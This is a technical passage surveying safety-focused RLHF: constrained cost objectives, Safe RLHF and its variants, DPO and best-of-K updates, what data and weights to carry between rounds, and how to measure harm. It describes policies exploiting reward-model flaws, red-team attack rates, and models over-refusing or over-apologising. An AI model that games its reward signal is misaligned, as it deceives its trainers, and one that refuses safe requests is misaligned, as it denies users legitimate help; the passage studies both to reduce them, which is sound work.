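In this invented example, response A gives the fireworks technician the firing current and a parts list, while response B withholds them and points to the safety standards. A has a helpfulness score of 4 and a cost of 1, which makes it barely unsafe. B has a helpfulness score of 1 and a cost of −3. On Llama 2's scale from 0 to 1, A would score 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.27 for safety, and B would score 0.73 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. The mixed model's scores are assumed separately, since they can't be derived from the other numbers.

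| Design | Setting | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mixed model | depends on the data | 2.0 | 1.5 | A |
| Fixed weight | $\nu = 0.5$ | 3.5 | 2.5 | A |
| Fixed weight | $\nu = 2$ | 2.0 | 7.0 | B |
| Switch | prompt without a risk tag | 0.98 | 0.73 | A |
| Switch | prompt with a risk tag | 0.27 | 0.95 | B |
| Limit on average cost | $\lambda = 0.5$ | 2.33 | 1.67 | A |
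| Limit on average cost | $\lambda = 1.16$ | 1.31 | 2.07 | B |

With a fixed weight, the preference changes at $\nu = 0.75$, where both responses score 3.25. The developer chooses in advance whether to set the weight above or below that value, and the choice applies to every prompt. With the switch, the result depends on whether someone tagged the prompt, because A's safety score of 0.27 is low but clears the threshold.

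Under Safe RLHF, the preference also changes when the multiplier $\lambda$ is 0.75, but $\lambda$ depends on the policy's other responses. If those become very safe, $\lambda$ falls, and the same training run that favoured B can begin to favour A.

### Testing the moving price

Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged how often each trained policy beat the starting model on helpfulness and on harmlessness. Weights of 0.5 and below, or 5 and above, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 produced more balanced improvements, but smaller ones than Safe RLHF.

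The size of this advantage is surprising, because a multiplier that settles at a constant value trains the policy just as a fixed weight of that value would. Part of the gain may come from the multiplier rising while the policy is harmful and falling afterwards. But the fixed weights tested were also widely spaced, with none between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, and a better one may lie in one of those gaps. Even then, the adaptive multiplier would find a suitable value without seven training runs. It also lets developers choose a cost limit instead of a weight, and the limit is easier to interpret if the cost model's zero is reliable.

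When the researchers replaced the cost model with a plain safety classifier and used its raw output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less. A classifier learns to separate safe responses from unsafe ones, but not to tell which of two unsafe responses is worse. Early in training, when many responses are unsafe, the policy needs that information to improve step by step. This result supports the two-part loss, in which the comparisons give the direction of improvement and the labels fix the position of zero.

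### The trouble with an average

A limit on average cost lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, a policy's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the policy satisfies a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful.

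The limit of −3 that Safe RLHF used in later rounds would reject this case, but it would allow costs of −12 and 5, which average −3.5. Under a stricter limit, other responses must be safer to offset a harmful one, but they can still offset it.

The signal $R - \lambda C$ has the same weakness. Lowering a refusal's cost from −10 to −15 raises the signal as much as lowering a harmful answer's cost from 5 to 0. The first change may be easier to make, perhaps by adding one more warning to a reply that was already safe. This is also true when λ is fixed, so the objection applies to weighted sums generally.

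Compensation also occurs in trained models. Peng and colleagues evaluated the published Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and found an average cost of −12.5. Yet 9% of its responses had a positive cost, which marks them as unsafe. When they applied Safe RLHF to Llama 3.2 3B, the average cost was −6.9 and 23% of responses had a positive cost.

They also trained on prompts for which the starting model already met the average limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF made the model little safer, as one would expect when the limit is already met.

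#### Counting only the harm

Rectified policy optimisation, the remedy that Peng and colleagues propose, replaces every negative cost with zero:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda \max(C(x,y),\,0)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}$$

In the two-prompt example, the costs become 0 and 5, averaging 2.5, so the safe answer cannot offset the harmful one. Safe responses earn only their helpfulness score, so making them safer brings no reward. The multiplier grows in proportion to the average remaining harm and never falls, though the researchers cap it to keep training stable.

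| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | rectified | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | imitation only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | rectified | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

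The reward model also rated the rectified versions as more helpful than the Safe RLHF versions. The cost-model column is weak evidence on its own because the same cost model supplied the training signal. The rectified method's advantage was even larger when judged by GPT-4o, which did not supply that signal. GPT-4o judged mostly different prompts, so the levels in the two columns are not directly comparable.

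Peng and colleagues present the comparison as a test of the rectified cost alone, but the runs differed in other ways too. For Llama 3.2 3B, the policy's learning rate was 2.5 times as high in the rectified run as in the Safe RLHF run, which may explain some of the gain.

Rectification treats a response with a cost of −0.1 the same as one with a cost of −10, so training doesn't push the policy to keep a margin below zero, and a cost model is most likely to misjudge responses close to zero. A moderately negative boundary would restore some margin. The method also doesn't guarantee that every response is safe, because the proof that it solves the strict problem lets $\lambda$ grow without limit, whereas real training caps it.

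#### Being confident about the average

A different worry is that developers estimate the average cost from a sample, and the true average may be higher. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this in two steps. During training they require the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay under the limit, which is deliberately pessimistic. They then test the finished policy on prompts kept out of training and compute an upper bound on its average cost:

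$$U = \bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the average over $m$ test responses, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution at the chosen confidence level. If $U$ is above the limit, the procedure returns no model, and the developer may go back to the old one. At 90% confidence, a policy that breaks the limit should pass the test at most one time in ten.

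In 30 trials with a small model, the procedure never returned a policy that broke the limit. In another experiment, the researchers tested five limits, from 0 down to −12, with one run per limit. Safe RLHF met all but the strictest two, −9 and −12, while the high-confidence method met all five. This mainly shows that a pessimistic target helps a policy reach a strict limit.

This does not answer the objection about averages. Imagine a test of 4,000 responses in which half have a cost of −10 and half a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, the standard deviation is 7.5, and the upper bound at 90% confidence is about −2.35. That is well below a limit of zero, so the policy passes even though half its responses are harmful. The pessimistic training target discourages such a wide spread, but the final guarantee covers only the average. It also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as the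 test set, but attackers will send a different mix.

The meaning of a zero cost is also uncertain, because the researchers fitted their cost model only to comparisons and left out the part of the loss that uses safety labels. The remaining loss doesn't tie zero to what annotators consider safe, so even a correct guarantee may apply to the wrong boundary.

#### Watching the worst responses

Other methods target the responses with the lowest rewards. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objective built on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. For each prompt, training maximises the average reward of the worst fraction of the policy's responses. If the fraction is a fifth and the policy gives ten responses, only the two with the lowest rewards count. These are the most harmful responses only if the reward accounts for harm. With a pure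 helpfulness score, training would focus on the least useful answers instead.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, apply the idea to costs. They sort the costs of the trained policy and of the reference model and compare them percentile by percentile:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q),\, 0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

$Q(q)$ is the cost below which a share $q$ of responses falls, and $\kappa$ is the improvement training must achieve. The weights $w(q)$ set how much each percentile counts. Equal weights count all responses equally, while CVaR weights count only the most harmful ones.

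Even with equal weights, the formula lets improvement in some responses make up for deterioration in others, because it counts only the improvements. Suppose half the reference model's responses have a cost of −5 and half have a cost of 5, while the new policy's costs are −30 and 8. The safe half improves by 25, which contributes 12.5 and meets the researchers' requirement of 10, even though the harmful half has become worse. The paper's guarantee applies only when no percentile deteriorates, a condition the researchers say is typical near the end of training.

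The results fit this concern. The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 97% for CVaR weights and 92% for equal weights. Five of the seven weightings beat Safe RLHF. But CVaR weights also produced less helpful responses, and they did only slightly better on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts absent from training. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they won 29% of comparisons, lost 25% and tied the rest. These researchers also fitted their cost model only to comparisons, so the percentages do not mean that people would label the responses safe.

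### Written safety rules as an input

All these methods build one definition of harm into the cost model. A hospital, a bank and a fiction-writing service may need different definitions, and with a conventional reward model, changing the rules requires new judgements, a new reward model and another training run. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the reward model the rules as text. The model takes a conversation, its last reply and a list of forbidden categories with their descriptions, and outputs a safety score between 0 and 1. Developers can then change the rules without refitting the reward model, but they still have to retrain the policy to change its behaviour.

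The researchers trained the reward model on existing conversations while varying the rules. In one method, a language model proposes a category that a safe reply would violate. Adding that category to the rules makes the example unsafe without changing the conversation. Removing the categories that a reply violates makes an unsafe example safe. The reward model therefore cannot succeed by memorising one notion of harm.

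The other method teaches the reward model degrees of strictness. A language model lists kinds of violation within a category, orders them by severity, and writes guidelines that forbid the worst kinds and allow the rest. The reward model learns from pairs of stricter and looser guidelines applied to the same reply. The guidelines didn't always have the intended effect, so the researchers kept a pair only if they were statistically confident that the stricter guideline flagged more than 95% of the replies that the looser one flagged. When they inspected 100 of the remaining pairs, 85% had the intended order.

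On two benchmarks with changing rules, the model reached F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 94.6% (CoSApien) and 75.8% (DynaBench). The lower score suggests that following unfamiliar rules is still difficult. Jiang and colleagues also report a better balance of helpfulness and safety in policies trained with the model. They argue that ordinary safety classifiers make poor rewards because their probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, which fits the weak result that Safe RLHF reports for a classifier.

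Configurable scores change what counts as harmful, but developers still have to decide how to combine them with helpfulness. If training limits the average score, safe answers can still offset harmful ones. The rectified cost and the tail measures could in principle also use configurable scores.

The weight can also depend on the request. *Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model for prompts that combine images and text. The model scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately and also gives a combined score, with weights that vary by query. Helpfulness might get all the weight for a plainly harmless question and half for a neutral one. The model takes no written rules, so it learns which queries to treat as risky from its training data. On pairs with a clear difference in quality, its combined score picked the better response 96% of the time, compared with 79% for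 a model trained to give a single score. GPT-4o supplied both the quality scores and the initial weights, so these figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, not with people.

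## Updating the model and choosing what the next round inherits

Developers must choose how to train the policy on the reward signal and what to carry into the next round. Each round produces new comparisons, a new reward model and new policy weights. Most teams keep the comparisons, but some discard the weights and restart training from the model they had before the first round.

### Ways to update the policy

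PPO needs fresh responses throughout training because each iteration changes the policy that generates them. For *Llama 2*, Meta ran 200 to 400 iterations with 512 responses in each. One iteration took about 330 seconds for the largest model, so a full run took roughly 18 to 37 hours. PPO weighs each response's score against the KL penalty, so the size of the score matters as well as its rank.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a newer variant, samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average. If four responses score 3, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 1. The update makes the first response more likely, leaves the second alone and makes the other two less likely.

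A simpler method, called rejection sampling or best-of-K, is to sample K responses, keep the one the reward model scores highest, and fine-tune the policy to imitate it. It needs only the reward model's ranking, and developers can generate all the responses before training starts. Meta used it alone for the early RLHF versions of Llama 2 and added PPO afterwards, starting each PPO run from the best-of-K model. Meta sampled responses only from the 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the smaller models on the best ones.

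Sampling more answers per prompt (a larger K) makes the policy more likely to find a good one. If 10% of its answers to a prompt are safe, ten samples include at least one safe answer 65% of the time, and thirty samples do so 96% of the time. But if 1% of answers exploit a flaw in the reward model and receive the top score, the same increase in samples raises the chance of selecting one from 10% to 26%. If every sample is harmful, the policy learns to imitate the least harmful one unless developers remove it.

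Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without scoring responses during the update. It relies on the fact that the KL-penalised objective has a known best policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the Bradley-Terry loss can be written with the policy's own probabilities:

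$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the preferred response 148 times as probable and the other 1/148 as probable. The logarithms are then 5 and −5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy in effect predicts the judge's choice with 73% probability, and the loss falls to 0.31.

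The loss would be the same if the logarithms were −5 and −15, with both responses less probable than before. DPO can therefore lower the loss while making the preferred response less probable. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the successor to Llama 2, describes adding a second term to the loss to keep the preferred responses probable.

Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds that combined best-of-K and DPO. In each round, the team fitted a reward model, used it to pick the best of typically 10 to 30 responses per prompt, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the chosen responses and other examples. The team then trained the fine-tuned model with DPO on human comparisons. It also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

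#### How fresh the responses need to be

DPO can learn from responses that any model generated at any time, but old responses make it less effective. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different schedules for generating new responses. The table gives the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test judged by GPT-4, and its accuracy on a set of maths problems.

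| Training | New responses from the latest policy | AlpacaEval | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| DPO | only before training | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| DPO | every 10 updates | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| DPO | every update | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | every update | 75.2% | 58.1% |

Refreshing the responses periodically gave nearly all the benefit of refreshing them at every update. On maths, a refresh every 100 updates was enough. The choice of algorithm seems to matter less than whether the responses come from a recent policy.

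However, generating fresh responses does not by itself make a new round. On the instruction-following task, the reward model stayed fixed throughout, so fresh responses could not correct its errors. The tests also did not measure harm.

Lanchantin and colleagues describe DPO and GRPO as the standard methods for aligning language models. Recent safety training uses both direct preference training and reinforcement learning on scored responses. Ali and colleagues used DPO in their 2025 experiments on whose toxicity ratings to follow, and OpenAI rewarded and penalised GPT-5's own answers in its safe-completion training.

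### A test of what to inherit

Wolf and colleagues tested different ways of carrying comparisons, reward models and policy weights from one round to the next. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and they used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. Because this "gold" model defined which answers were good, the researchers could see when a policy's score rose under its own reward model but fell under the gold model. The reward models they trained had only 70 million or 160 million parameters.

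In each of four rounds, the gold model judged pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then fitted a new reward model and trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds, because over-optimisation can ruin some runs but not others.

#### Old comparisons

The researchers tried training the reward model on only the newest comparisons, on a sample from all rounds, and on every comparison collected so far. Using every comparison worked best, most clearly when the policy had a moderate KL divergence from the supervised model, between 50 and 200. Beyond about 200, the first-round policy's true score fell below zero, while fourth-round policies stayed above zero under all three options.

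By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had also learned from four times as many comparisons as the others. Sampling from all rounds, which mixed old and new comparisons without increasing the total, was only slightly better than using the newest set, so most of the gain seems to come from the amount of data. This is still a good reason to keep old comparisons, since the developer has already paid for them and reusing them mainly adds reward-model training time.

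*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also reports that mixing older and newer comparisons produced a better policy than using either alone, although a reward model supplied the older labels. Theoretical work usually pools comparisons too. For example, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a procedure that adds one comparison per iteration and refits the reward model to all comparisons so far.

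For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on all available comparisons but mainly used the most recent batches for DPO. A reward model has to give bad answers low scores even after the policy has stopped producing them, or later training may bring them back. DPO adjusts the probabilities of the responses in its data, so comparisons of answers that the policy no longer produces are less useful.

Old comparisons should be especially valuable for reducing harm, because later policies produce fewer blatantly harmful answers for a reward model to learn from. But their labels can go out of date. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers update safety policies between rounds, as well as data and reward models. If a developer decides that an answer once labelled harmful is now acceptable, pooling old and new labels trains the reward model on contradictory rules, so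 those cases need new labels.

#### Old reward models

A developer could also keep the earlier reward models and combine their scores. An answer that exploits a flaw in the newest model may still receive a low score from an older one. For example, if three models score an answer at 3, 2.5 and −1, the average is 1.5 and the minimum is −1. Training on the minimum would discourage that answer much more strongly.

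Wolf and colleagues tried using the average of the reward models' scores, the minimum score, and a single model made by averaging the parameters of all the earlier ones. With the smaller reward models, none of these clearly beat using the newest reward model alone. With the larger ones, the average and the minimum did almost as well by the fourth round as pooling all the comparisons.

Combining scores also takes more computation with each round, because every reward model has to score every response during training. Taking the minimum also requires the scores to be on a common scale, which comparisons alone do not provide. If one model's scores all happen to be ten points lower, it will always set the minimum. Averaging the parameters avoids running several models, but it did not match pooling either. When the old comparisons are available, fitting one new reward model to all of them is simpler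 and at least as good.

#### Starting weights

Anthropic trained a new policy from the initial model in each round of its 2022 project. Meta also restarted from the base model for each RLHF version of Llama 2, and fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3 model again in every round. Each policy still influences the next because it generates responses for the new training data. *SIRI* (2025) describes the same pattern in work on reasoning, where the current model generates the data used to fine-tune the base model again.

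Safe RLHF instead builds on the previous policy. Dai and colleagues used the supervised model as the KL reference in the first round and the first-round policy in the second. This preserves what the policy has learned, but the KL penalty then limits only the latest round's changes.

If each of three rounds raises the logarithm of a response's probability by 19, as in the earlier example of a 200-token response, the total change from the supervised model is 57. With Safe RLHF's $\beta$ of 0.1, the third round's penalty is 1.9 if the reference is the second-round policy, but 5.7 if it is the supervised model. If the reference is updated each round, the policy can drift far from the supervised model without receiving a large penalty in any single round.

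Wolf and colleagues compared restarting from the supervised model with continuing from the latest policy. They also tested a compromise that averages the weights:

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}$$

Here $\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}}$ and $\theta_{k-1}$ are the previous round's weights before and after training. Round $k$ starts from the latest policy if $\eta = 1$ and from the same weights as round $k-1$ if $\eta = 0$.

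Restarting was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, and their average true score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. The researchers attribute this partly to less varied responses from the policy. PPO can reinforce a better answer only if the policy sometimes produces it, so a better reward model may come too late to help. The compromise improved steadily on average, especially with a larger reward model, but the worst runs did not recover.

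However, the comparison puts continued training at a disadvantage. After four rounds, a continued policy had trained for 24,000 steps, while a restarted policy had trained for only the latest 6,000. The KL coefficient was also just 0.0001. Safe RLHF continued through three rounds without a similar collapse, using a coefficient of 0.1 and mixing supervised examples into the training, although the coefficients are not directly comparable because the rewards are on different scales. Continuing may therefore work with a stronger penalty and early stopping, but the developer needs an earlier checkpoint to return to if the policy goes wrong.

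Restarting throws away useful learning, so the policy has to make all its progress again within one round. It also doesn't break the feedback loop that Gauthier and colleagues analyse, because the old policy still generates the new reward model's data. When *Alignment Tampering* (2026) combined pooling with restarting in a model whose better answers also carried a bias, the bias kept growing strongly through round three. By round five, training suppressed it, but only with smaller gains in quality.

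Gains flattened after about three rounds in Wolf's experiments, but a commercial assistant may need more. The findings are better evidence about which options are fragile than about when to stop. The models were tiny, the gold model labeled more consistently than human judges would, and every round drew on the same kind of general instructions. None of the tests measured harm specifically, and nobody was inventing new attacks between rounds.

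### Skills lost between rounds

A new policy can be better on average and still do worse than an older one at some tasks. Through the third RLHF version of Llama 2, Meta chose best-of-K answers only from the preceding version's samples. The third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines in poems.

From then on, Meta also included the best samples from all earlier versions. *Llama 2* reports that this improved performance considerably and solved the problem, but it gives no figures, and the team had noticed the lost skill by reading outputs. The fix makes sense because every version restarted from the base model, so a skill from an earlier round could reach the next one only through the training examples. If the samples selected from the second version contained few good rhymes, the third version had few examples of rhyming to learn from.

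The policy could lose a safety skill in the same way. If a team fills a new round with the latest role-play attacks, the policy may train on few examples of answering a distressed user or a technician with a legitimate question about explosives. Keeping good answers from earlier rounds in the training data provides examples of both.

Later work on AI agents shows how large such losses can be. In *ACLArena* (2026), one fine-tuning method raised a model's score on a search task from 25.0 to 38.0 but lowered its scores on telecom tasks from 45.9 to 21.7 and on instruction following from 84.8 to 53.6. An average over many tasks can hide these losses, so developers need to test old skills separately.

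In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues used a different safeguard, also training the policy to imitate the original supervised examples during reinforcement learning. They weighted this part of the loss at 8 in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. This imitation helps preserve skills that the supervised data cover, but it cannot protect a skill the policy learned only in a later round.

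Unwanted habits can also pass from one round to the next, because much of the training data comes from earlier models. In the early rounds of Llama 3, Meta found too many emojis and exclamation marks in the data. It also limited how often phrases such as "I'm sorry" appeared to make the model less apologetic. Otherwise, a reward model that associates apologies with safety could keep selecting them, and each new policy would relearn the habit.

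Selecting samples helps only if the method reliably picks better ones. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on code the model had generated, its performance did not improve and sometimes got worse. Meta then ran the generated programs and used test failures to filter and correct them. Developers have no equally clear test for harmful advice, so they rely on reward models and human checks.

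### One transition, step by step

The following procedure combines the better-supported choices from these projects. It restarts the policy but keeps the data.

1. **Choose the policy that will generate the new data.** Use held-out prompts and human checks to select a checkpoint, since the highest reward-model score may be a sign of over-optimisation. Save the earlier checkpoints as well.
2. **Collect new comparisons.** Write fresh attacks and ordinary requests, and have people compare the latest policy's answers. Include some answers from the previous policy, as Meta did for Llama 2, to add variety and show directly whether the new version is better.
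3. **Pool the comparisons.** Add the new judgements to the old ones and relabel cases where the safety rules have changed. Set aside part of every batch for testing. Meta held out 1,000 examples from each batch for Llama 2.
4. **Refit the reward model.** Start from the same initial weights as before and train on all the remaining comparisons. If the method uses a cost model, refit that too. Test each model separately on old and new responses, because a good average can hide poor accuracy on the latest policy.
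5. **Prepare the starting policy.** Return to the supervised model, or fine-tune the pretrained model again on good answers from every earlier version. Remove repeated habits such as needless apologies.
6. **Update the policy.** With PPO or GRPO, generate new responses throughout training. With DPO, use recent comparisons and refresh the responses periodically if a reward model can rank them. With best-of-K, adjust the sampling temperature again, because Meta found that the best setting changed after RLHF.
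7. **Compare the new policy with the old one.** Test harmful requests, harmless requests and skills from earlier rounds separately. If the new policy has lost something important, return to the saved checkpoint and correct the data or the reward model before starting another round.

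## Measuring whether the rounds reduced harm

A policy can give fewer harmful answers in a test because it has become safer, or because it now refuses almost everything. The test may also have become too easy, since old attacks often stop working once a policy has trained on them. Developers therefore need several measures and a fair comparison with a single round of training. They reported progress in all of the best-documented runs, which date from 2022 and 2023, but in none of those runs did they compare harm with a single round of training on the same amount of data.

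### Four measures

The *harmful-response rate* is the share of responses on a fixed set of test prompts that judges label harmful. It is the most direct measure, but a low rate on a small test is weak evidence. Suppose a policy gives no harmful responses to 300 independent prompts. If its true rate were 1%, the chance of this clean result would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

or about 5%. With 95% confidence, the test rules out rates above roughly 1%, but a true rate just below that is still possible. In general, a clean test of $n$ prompts leaves room for a rate of about $3/n$. At a rate of 1%, a million similar prompts would produce 10,000 harmful responses.

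The arithmetic assumes that the prompts are independent. If a red team writes 30 attacks and makes ten variants of each, the variants of each attack may succeed or fail together. The test then has only 30 independent results, and finding no successful attacks is compatible with a true success rate of 9.5%.

Sampling one response per prompt also hides how the failures are distributed. A 1% failure rate could mean that one prompt in a hundred always gets a harmful response, or that every prompt has a 1% chance of getting one. In the second case, an attacker who sends the same prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful response.

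Small improvements are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harmful responses from 2% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 2,300 prompts for each policy.

A *pairwise win rate* is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's response to another's. With more than two models, developers often convert win rates into Elo scores, as in chess. A lead of $\Delta$ points predicts a win rate of

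$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

A model that leads another by 100 Elo points wins 64% of comparisons, and one that leads by 400 wins 91%. Elo uses the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, with one unit of reward-model score equal to about 174 Elo points. Bai and colleagues use this conversion to compare their reward model's predictions with crowdworkers' choices.

A win rate compares one model with another and doesn't measure how often either responds harmfully. If two models both explain how to make a bomb and only one adds a warning, the one with the warning may win every comparison on harmlessness, even though both have a harmful-response rate of 100%. Win rates also depend on how ties are counted. In Meta's human evaluation of helpfulness, the largest Llama 2 chat model won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%. Leaving out the ties raises its win rate to 53%.

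The *reward-model score* takes little computation, but training pushes the policy to raise it whether or not the responses improve. Crowdworkers' Elo scores for Anthropic's weekly models did not match the reward model's predictions, and Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the gap to distribution shift. Developers can use the score to choose which versions to show to human evaluators, but they still need the evaluators' judgement.

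The refusal rate on safe prompts helps detect a policy that avoids harm by refusing everything. *Llama 2* counts a refusal as false only if the model cites an irrelevant safety concern, so declining to join a video call, which the model cannot do, does not count. Meta found false refusals in about 0.05% of responses to ordinary helpfulness prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 prompts that sound dangerous but are safe, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe, so developers need to report which kind of prompt they used.

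Refusal rates don't capture answers that contain little information. In Meta's safety test, the open model Falcon had about the same share of violations as the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. But Falcon's answers were typically only one or two sentences long, and its average combined rating for safety and helpfulness was 3.88 out of 5, compared with 4.45 for the Llama model.

### A large fall with several possible causes

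Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers label responses to a set of evaluation prompts. The share labeled harmful fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45% after three rounds of Safe RLHF. Helpfulness also rose, so the policy did not become safer simply by refusing everything.

| Judge | Elo gain in helpfulness | Implied win rate over Alpaca-7B | Elo gain in harmlessness | Implied win rate over Alpaca-7B |
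|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 363.86 | 89% | 237.98 | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 244.91 | 80% | 268.31 | 82% |

Human evaluators and GPT-4 agree that both qualities improved but disagree about which improved more. The researchers call the two sets of results almost consistent. That is a fair description of the direction of change, but a generous one given that the results differ by 119 points on helpfulness.

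The rounds differed in much more than their number:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new safety prompts | mainly public datasets | attacks on the first-round policy added | attacks on the second-round policy added |
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Reference for the KL penalty | supervised model | first-round policy | second-round policy |
| Weight on imitating supervised examples | 8 | 2 | 1 |
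| Starting value of the multiplier $\lambda$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size for $\lambda$ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Training epochs | 3 | 3 | 4 |

According to the project's reward and cost models, the first round made many harmful responses harmless, and the second removed more of the remaining harm. The third mainly made responses more helpful while keeping most of them harmless. Dai and colleagues explain that by then the policy was safe enough for training to put less weight on reducing harm.

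Because so much changed between rounds, we can't tell from the results how much of the fall in harmful responses came from repetition. Fitting the reward and cost models to each new policy's responses may have helped. The added attacks may also have helped, because they exposed weaknesses that the original prompts did not. The stricter cost limit in the second round could have reduced harm without any new data. Three rounds also provided more training and more human judgements than one.

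The test set also affects the result. It combined prompts written for the 14 harm categories, public prompts kept out of training, and a tenth of the attacks from each red-teaming phase. The researchers trained on other attacks from the same phases, so the 2.45% partly measures resistance to familiar kinds of attack. They had also collected attacks that worked on the first- or second-round policy, so those two policies may look worse on this test than on independently chosen attacks.

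In Peng and colleagues' evaluation, by contrast, GPT-4o judged only 51% of the Safe RLHF model's responses safe. This doesn't contradict the 2.45%, because the prompts and judge were different, but it shows how much such rates depend on the test.

The most important missing control is a single round of training on the pooled data. Dai and colleagues fitted "unified" reward and cost models to a balanced sample of comparisons from all three rounds, but used them only for evaluation. They explain that they did not use these models to train a policy in a single round because the data arrived in stages and red-teaming required the intermediate policies. That is a good reason to start with several rounds, but once they had all the data, they could have returned to Alpaca-7B and trained it in one round. If that policy had matched the third-round one, the benefit of the rounds would have come from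 the data collected along the way rather than from repeated policy updates.

### Five versions of Llama 2

Meta compared answers from five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2 with ChatGPT's on 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2 higher on both safety and helpfulness after the third version. With GPT-4 as the judge, which Meta considered more neutral, Llama 2's lead was smaller, but the latest version still won more than 60% of comparisons. These results show progress relative to ChatGPT but don't measure what share of responses was harmful.

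The researchers knew that their reward models might give inflated scores to policies trained on them. As a check, they also scored the policies with a more general reward model, fitted to public datasets, and had not yet seen the two sets of scores diverge. They suggest that updating the reward models in each round may have helped prevent this.

Meta's human safety test is better evidence about harm, but it covers only the final models. It contained 1,351 single-message prompts and 623 longer conversations, all adversarial. Three people rated each response from 1 to 5, and a response counted as a violation if at least two of them gave it a 1 or 2. The Llama 2 chat models had violation rates similar to or lower than those of the other models tested, including ChatGPT. Across models, longer conversations led to more unsafe responses than single messages.

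The raters agreed closely, averaging 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lower for models with more violations, so the average was probably high because many of Llama 2's answers were plainly safe. Meta also warns that its content standards were likely to favour its own models. The test compared the finished models with others but did not include the earlier versions, so it does not show how much each round contributed.

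The red-team records are more useful for measuring changes between versions. More than 350 people took part in Meta's exercises, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. The researchers counted how many prompts per person per hour produced a violation. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of attacks and fixes, or from about one violation every 33 minutes to one every two and a quarter hours.

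Unlike a fixed set of prompts, this measure lets attackers adapt to the new model. But it depends on who is attacking and how much they know. A team may get better with practice or run out of ideas, and either would change the rate even if the model stayed the same.

Meta also retested prompts that had worked as attacks in earlier exercises, and each new candidate rejected 90% of them on average. Because Meta trained on data from these exercises, the figure mainly shows that Meta was fixing known problems, though not all of them.

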